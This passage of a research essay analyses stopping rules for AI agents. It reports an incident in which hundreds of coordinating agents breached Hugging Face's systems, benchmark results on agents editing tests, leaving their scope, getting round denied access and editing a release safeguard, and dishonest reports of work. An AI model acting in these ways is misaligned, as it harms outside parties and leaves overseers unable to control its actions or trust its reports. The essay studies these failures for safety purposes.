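Messages from other agents also mattered. On 11 July, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% within a day. If each agent had acted alone at the illustrative rate of 0.05 per hour, that rise would have taken about 42 hours. Agents that reached the board during the attack joined in very quickly, so they didn't need much time on the board to be persuaded. Roughly 700 agents took part, but they didn't each decide independently to break the rules.

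To help the others, some agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs or ruin their tasks, often after other agents had pressed them to. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn about the scorer. Persistence on its own task can't explain that choice, which looks more like an effect of training agents to collaborate. OpenAI thinks this training taught them to use improvised channels as well as official ones.

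The agents also lacked safeguards that OpenAI's customers normally get. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its scope while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products. In the illustrative model, a crossing rate one hundredth as high would cut the chance of a crossing during 24 hours on an impossible task from 70% to 1.2%, without shortening any runs. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and it doesn't say whether the agents worked for equally long with both set-ups. If they did, persistence is far less dangerous when an agent's instructions and harness discourage it from leaving its scope.

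Weak isolation better explains why the agents' attempts succeeded than why the agents made them. In May, the agent with the spreadsheet tried to get out and failed, and better-protected servers might have stopped the agents in July too. OpenAI also missed chances to intervene. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

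A blocked task wasn't enough by itself to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 of them had tasks that no model had solved, more than three times the number that used the board. The others may have given up, run out of budget, stayed within bounds or broken rules somewhere else. Wijk and colleagues couldn't compare them, because OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of contact with the board or the attack.

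We therefore can't tell from the data how an agent would have behaved on the same task for the same number of hours without the message board or the earlier training, or with the missing safeguards in place. The persistent model was also the one trained to collaborate, and the longest tasks were also the ones with no legitimate solution. A proper test would give one model matched pairs of possible and impossible tasks and keep it working equally long on both, perhaps by waiting to tell it that it had succeeded. It would then add or remove the message board and the safeguards one at a time. If agents went out of bounds equally often per hour on both kinds of task, that would suggest that impossible tasks are dangerous mainly because agents spend so long on them.

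### Impossible tasks in controlled tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of an impossible task. It changed the tests for ordinary programming problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent could then pass only by taking a shortcut, such as editing the tests or writing code that handled only those particular cases, so the pass rate measured cheating. In one version built from real software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. The rates varied with the wording of the prompt and with how much access the agent had to the tests.

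These agents broke rules on blocked tasks without a message board or a days-long budget, so neither is necessary. *Unfinished-Bench* also found that agents often broke rules before any restart. A blocked task can be enough to produce a small violation quickly. But cheating on a unit test takes a few lines of code, while the attack on Hugging Face took hundreds of agents days of work. Long effort may therefore affect how far an agent can go after it first breaks a rule more than whether it breaks one.

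## Whether rules for giving up can serve as a safety control

A rule for giving up has to pass four tests to be useful as a safety control. It must be precise enough that two people would agree on whether an agent had broken it. Compliance must be measurable from the record of a run. The rule must still hold when conditions change, for instance when the agent gets a different tool or a harder task. And it must stay in force even if an operator wants to remove it. The table applies these tests to six kinds of rule.

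| Rule | Specifying it | Measuring it | When conditions change | If the operator wants it gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget of time or tokens | Easy | Easy | The right limit varies with the task | Can raise it or restart the agent |
| Failure count | Needs a definition of failure | Fairly easy | A count that suits one tool may not suit another | Can raise it or restart the agent |
| Threshold on the evidence | Easy to write as a formula | Needs reliable estimates of success | Adapts if the estimates stay reliable | Can lower it |
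| Price on effort in training | Easy | Only through the agent's behaviour | The agent may keep habits it learned at an old price | Has to retrain the model or push it to continue |
| Asking a person | Hard to say which doubts justify a question | Easy, since questions leave a record | Works badly when the person is busy | Can approve everything |
| Stopping at the edge of scope | Easy for explicit limits, hard for implied ones | Easy if the harness logs every action | Permissions can change partway through a task | Can widen the scope |

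None of these rules passes every test. The simplest are easy to specify and measure but don't adapt, and the ones that adapt depend on judgments that agents often get wrong.

### Limits on time and on failures

The illustrative model of the July incident gives an idea of what a time limit can achieve. In that model, 22% of tasks are impossible, agents solve the others at a rate of one per hour, and an agent that is still working leaves its scope at a rate of 0.05 per hour. Suppose a task counts as solved only if the agent finishes it without leaving its scope first. If s is the solving rate and x the crossing rate, the chance of solving a solvable task within T hours is

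[s/(s + x)] × [1 − e^(−(s + x)T)].

| Time limit | Runs that leave scope | Solvable tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 19% | 95.2% |
| 6 hours | 9.4% | 95.1% |
| 3 hours | 6.6% | 91.2% |
| 1 hour | 3.5% | 62% |

Cutting the limit from 24 hours to 3 lowers crossings from about 19% to 7% of all runs, and success on solvable tasks from about 95% to 91%. In 1,000 runs, that means about 125 fewer crossings and 32 fewer solved tasks. A six-hour limit halves the crossings and loses only about one solved task in 1,000 runs, because more than 99% of the agents still working at six hours have impossible tasks.

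How low the limit should go depends on how much harm a crossing does. After t hours, the chance that an unfinished task is solvable is

v(t) = 0.78e^(−t) / (0.78e^(−t) + 0.22).

Let H be the number of solved tasks needed to offset the harm from one crossing. An agent that keeps working solves tasks at a rate of v(t) × s and does expected harm at a rate of xH, so it should stop when v(t) falls to xH/s. The best time limit is 4.2 hours if H is 1, three hours if H is 3, and 1.3 hours if H is 10. If H is above about 16, the agent shouldn't start. A time limit therefore suits moderate harms. For an attack on another company, H might be in the thousands, and the work would be worthwhile only if the crossing rate were much lower.

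A sensible limit also depends on how long solvable tasks take, which the operator may not know. If they take ten hours on average, a three-hour limit still reduces crossings from 41% of runs to 12%, but it also reduces success on solvable tasks from 65% to 24%.

Restarts and copies can undo a limit completely. An agent with an impossible task has a 14% chance of crossing within three hours. If the harness restarts it seven times, or runs eight copies side by side, the chance of at least one crossing is 70%, the same as for a single 24-hour run. A limit on each agent therefore does little unless the task has a limit too. The agents in July also handed work on to each other, so a limit on the task would have had to include that work.

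A failure count is a little more flexible, since an agent that keeps making progress can continue. But someone has to define a failure. Zhang and colleagues' harness rule relied on agents' own judgments of which results were useless. If developers trained agents under that rule, an agent could gain more time by calling a useless result useful, which would reset the count. A count for one approach may also lead the agent to try a forbidden one, so the harness would need a second count for the whole task.

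### Stopping on the evidence

A threshold on the evidence stops an agent when it has become unlikely to succeed. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out such a rule for a small model that can hand a question to a larger one. At each step, the small model updates B, its estimate of the chance that its finished answer will be right. Each step costs κ, a handover costs γ, and a wrong answer costs L. If the larger model is right with probability r and m steps remain, handing over now is better than finishing alone when

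B < r − γ/L + mκ/L.

The small model can also take one more step and learn something from it before deciding. Shaikh proves that the best policy with this option is also a threshold on B, provided that the signals the model learns from are independent once we know whether its answer will be right. The threshold changes during the run and can rise or fall.

In Shaikh's simulation, the small model is right 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each of the 40 steps. Under the simple formula, the small model hands over at the first step if its chance of being right is below a threshold of 0.83, so it hands over 62% of questions almost immediately. Under the best policy, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumps to 0.75. The small model should therefore carry on until it is nearly certain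 to fail, because the penalty for another step is so small. When Shaikh made the step penalty ten times as large, the best threshold for the first half of the run rose to about 1, so the small model should hand over at once.

Cheap steps can therefore delay a request for help even when an agent does everything right. The delay is reasonable only if the extra steps are harmless. If each step cost 0.002 and also did an expected 0.018 of harm to other people, the total would be 0.02, ten times the cost alone, and the small model should hand the task over at the start.

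The rule also depends heavily on how accurate B is. Shaikh proves that for a model using the simple formula, a poor estimate worsens the result by at most L times the average error in B. The worst errors come from runs that look successful but aren't. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing runs the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model handed over 37% of questions instead of 47%. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested made this kind of error when they rated doomed tasks as feasible until late in the run.

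Shaikh also tried the method on two real coding models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. It did better than a system that used the same resources but waited for a finished answer before deciding. The test confirmed two of three predictions, but it used a constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether the changing one works in practice.

Researchers can measure late stopping more directly on tasks that they know to be infeasible. They can start from the first moment when decisive evidence about feasibility is available, and count anything the agent does towards the task after that as excess persistence. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) defines this moment, which may come only after the agent has used a tool, and applies the idea to tasks with missing prerequisites, conflicting instructions and hidden obstacles. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents that failed to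 notice that a task was infeasible used two to five times as many tokens as those that stopped early.

Developers can also build a threshold for giving up into the model by penalizing effort during training. Operators then can't delete the threshold from the harness, although they can still tell the agent to keep going. The penalty also encourages the agent to claim that it has finished when it hasn't, because that is the quickest way to save effort.

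### Asking a person

Handing an impossible task to a stronger model may only leave a more capable agent with the same problem. A person can change or cancel the task, but people have limited time and may answer carelessly if an agent asks them about everything.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. The information may be in the company's records, but each failed search makes that less likely. This is the learning model from the section on optimal stopping, with the added option of asking.

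Suppose the agent has finished everything else. Each search costs c, each period of delay costs w, and the manager's answer costs η of their time. There is also a separate cost for interrupting the manager, who is available in any period with probability a, so the average wait is 1/a periods. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that the best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One determines when the agent asks. The other determines when it stops searching while it waits for a reply. If the agent has asked and the manager is unavailable, another search is worthwhile when

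f × (η + w/a) > c,

where f is the chance that the search succeeds. The left side is what a successful search would save, the manager's answer and the rest of the wait, multiplied by the chance of saving it.

In their example, the records have a 60% chance of containing the information, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. A search costs 0.1, an answer from the manager and a period of delay cost 1 each, and the manager is available half the time. A waiting agent should therefore search while f is above 3.3%. After four failures f is 4.3%, and after five it is 2.2%, so the agent should stop after the fifth. When it should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the manager.

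| Cost of interrupting | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

The agent can reach either threshold first, because the penalty for an interruption affects its decision only until it asks. If the penalty is small, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. If the penalty is 60, it should make a sixth search that wouldn't be worth making if it had already asked.

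To use this rule for safety, an operator would have to add each search's expected harm to other people to its cost. If that harm were 0.3 per search, a waiting agent should stop after three failures instead of five.

Agents with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. Wang, Liu and Wang give an example in which the records have a 50% chance of holding the answer, and one search shows whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if that fails. An agent with one other task should ask immediately, because it can do that task while it waits. This lowers the total cost, even though it raises the chance that the manager has to answer, from 50% to 75%. An operator who judges agents by how rarely they ask would therefore discourage some questions that are worth asking.

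When several agents send questions to the same person, the best one to answer first depends on all the others in the queue. Wang, Liu and Wang address this by estimating how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Across 864 simulated cases, their method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and beat three common rules for when to ask by 18–31%. They assume that the person always answers correctly, but a tired reviewer may not.

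There is some evidence that requiring approval prevents harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a policy that tells agents when to pause for a user's approval, for example before a purchase. In workplace tests that OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes, the policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, a newer model released in September 2026, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Because the policy names particular actions, it is easier to specify than a general instruction to ask when in doubt.

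### Stopping at the edge of scope

An agent can also stop because its next step might be harmful or forbidden, however few attempts it has made. Bonagiri and colleagues tested such a rule in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They gave 12 models 144 tasks involving simulated bank accounts, medical records, smart locks and other tools. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. The researchers used one prompt to tell agents that they *could* quit, and another to tell them that they *must* quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

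An AI judge scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17, while the explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03. The results varied widely between models.

| Model | Tasks it quit when told it must | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
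| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The six proprietary models became 0.64 points safer on average but lost about 0.10 points of helpfulness. The six open-weight models gained only about 0.15 points of safety, and most of them rarely quit. An operator can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another. The tasks tested how agents handle doubt when they are about to act, so the results don't show whether an agent would still follow the instruction after hours of failure.

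OpenAI has tested agents on tasks that they mostly can't complete. After the Hugging Face incident, it took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the secret outside the authorised target. Reaching that copy took real effort, but it was easier than solving the problem. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In the system card, Sol's rate is 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort and 59.6% in a rerun on an updated version of the test. Astra stayed within the authorised target in that rerun even though it solved the assigned problem in just 1.3% of cases.

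OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to match this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is therefore some evidence that developers can teach models to respect scope in new situations. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and an unusual kind of problem.

The launch post also reports that Astra scored 100% on "Impossible ExploitGym", but the results table doesn't define the score or give one for any other model. A score of 100% is presumably good, because most of the other alignment results are labelled "lower is better" and this one isn't. It might be the share of impossible tasks on which Astra stayed within bounds, or the share on which it recognised that it couldn't succeed. Because it's unclear what the score measures, it adds little to the result with the planted secret.

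Another of OpenAI's tests starts just after an agent has received a warning or been denied access. Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI then gave Astra a simulated clock and different amounts of time. It went round the barrier in 17.2% of runs with four minutes, 15.4% with either 30 minutes or four hours, and 15.0% with a year. A shorter time limit would do very little to prevent this kind of violation. The rates may be similar partly because Astra didn't use all its time, since OpenAI notes that it spent less simulated time on tasks in the one-year setting.

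Agents find it harder to stay within scope when the scope changes. OpenAI's *dots* are always-on agents that run on Astra and handle one task after another. When OpenAI changed their permissions or instructions partway through a task, the agents responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. In another test, they had to work out from context what each new task allowed. They committed moderate scope violations in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. If every extra task added the same risk, the rate with ten would be about 16%, so much of the increase could come from having more chances to go wrong.

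### Reasons to doubt the zero

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got less favourable results from Astra. AISI simulated difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach any real system. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra still attacked them in 2 of 500.

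One clearer instruction cut the rate about thirtyfold, which is a strong argument for spelling out an agent's scope. But in a subset of runs that were more likely to go out of bounds, AISI found that Astra always considered scope in its reasoning, so it had not simply overlooked the question. It often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after getting only automated replies (27%), which makes asking a weak control.

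A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured weren't substantial evidence either way. In the ExploitGym test, OpenAI found that Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible. An agent that thinks a task is intentionally impossible has a reason to look for a trap, which it might not do in ordinary work.

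Suspicion could distort the AISI result in the opposite direction. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it may have attacked targets because it thought they weren't real. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the findings.

OpenAI's replay of 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff is less prone to this problem, though not free of it. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, and it still had about 57% fewer in runs where neither model mentioned a test. This check would miss a model that suspected a test without saying so, and OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's. In one flagged case, a user wanted to release unreviewed changes in an emergency, but a safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code, so Astra edited the safeguard to make an exception.

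These findings support the claim that Astra respects its limits more often than Sol did, but not that it never crosses them.

### Stopping honestly

An agent that stops in time can still cause trouble if it doesn't say why. For example, a user who believes a payment went through won't look for another way to make it. A safe stop therefore has to include an honest report. For an infeasible task, *Agentic Self-Awareness* requires the agent both to hold back and to identify what is blocking it.

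One of OpenAI's tests sets a task that would normally need a search tool, but the tool is unavailable. At maximum effort, Sol's final message failed to mention the missing tool in 77.8% of runs, compared with 1.6% for Astra. Astra's rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.3% with time budgets from four minutes to a year, so more time didn't make its reports much less honest.

Stopping and reporting don't always improve by the same amount. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. But in the test with warnings and refusals of access, GPT-6 Sol was only modestly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to look for a way around them. Developers therefore need to measure stopping and reporting separately.

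Training has to reward an honest report of failure more, on average, than a false claim of success. Suppose success earns 1, an honest report of failure earns R, and graders catch a false claim with probability d. If a caught claim earns nothing, lying earns 1 − d on average, so R must be greater than 1 − d. If graders catch 60% of false claims, for example, R must be more than 0.4. If a caught claim loses 1 instead, lying earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, which is less than an honest report earns even when R is 0.

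A penalty for false claims is better than generous credit for reporting failure, because the credit would encourage agents to give up on tasks they could have completed.

### Persisting within bounds

The crossing model partly supports the view that respect for scope makes rules for giving up unnecessary. An agent that never leaves its scope can work on an impossible task for a year and waste only computing. If safeguards cut the crossing rate to a hundredth of its original value, only 0.3% of 24-hour runs leave their scope, and agents solve nearly every solvable task. To reach 0.3% with a time limit alone, every run would have to stop in less than four minutes, by which point agents would have solved about 6% of the solvable tasks.

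Stopping is still a useful backup because safeguards can fail. With the lower crossing rate, a three-hour limit reduces crossings from 0.3% to 0.07%, while agents still solve 95% of solvable tasks. The limit also helps when someone has described the scope badly, as in the AISI runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet.

Persistence can also be valuable. Axios reported that Claude made its mathematical advance after some 650 failed ideas. An agent with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure would get that far in only about one in 690 runs, and a limit of 500 failures would have ended the work too early. People reviewing the work after the 400th failure would have had little reason to expect success.

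A failed idea in mathematics uses some computing but hurts nobody, so the crossing rate is close to zero and stopping early gains little. The same persistence is much riskier in an agent with network access and other people's passwords. Operators could therefore set loose limits on harmless work and tighten them as an agent gains the ability to affect outsiders. They could also let an agent keep thinking after it has used up its allowance for actions.

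Two older ideas limit how hard an agent optimises, which is related to how long it tries. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people *satisfice*, meaning they accept the first option that meets some standard instead of looking for the best. A satisficing agent stops sooner when a good-enough answer exists, but on an impossible task it never stops unless its standard falls. Simon thought people do lower their standards when a search goes badly. An AI agent could lower its standard by accepting an honest report of failure.

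Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, from 2016, starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by how well they should work and picks at random from the top fraction g. No action becomes more than 1/g times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If people would take a forbidden step once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would take one at most once in 100.

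That guarantee weakens as an agent persists. After 100 separate choices, the bound on the expected number of forbidden steps has risen to one, which offers little assurance. A quantilizer would therefore still need a rule for giving up, or a way to choose a whole plan at once instead of one action at a time.

### People who don't want the rule

An operator with a deadline may raise the budget, restart the agent or tell it to finish no matter what. A company that runs the model on its own computers can resist some of this. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while it works for outside customers, and can pause or end a conversation that seems to have gone beyond what is allowed, in some cases permanently. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can miss misbehaviour or step in too late. The monitor also doesn't cover one of the older ways of connecting to the model.

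The company can also count attempts across all of a customer's agents, which makes it harder to get around a limit by running more copies. A customer could still split the work between accounts or companies.

None of this works on a model with open weights, because its user controls the harness and can delete a budget or a failure count in minutes. The user can also retrain the model to remove a habit of stopping. Rules for giving up are therefore much better at preventing accidents than misuse. The operators in the gym and Hugging Face incidents did not want their agents to harm anyone, so they would have had little reason to remove a rule that prevented harm. An attacker would remove the rule first, which leaves defenders to rely on measures they control, such as fixing flaws, charging for attempts and detecting intruders.
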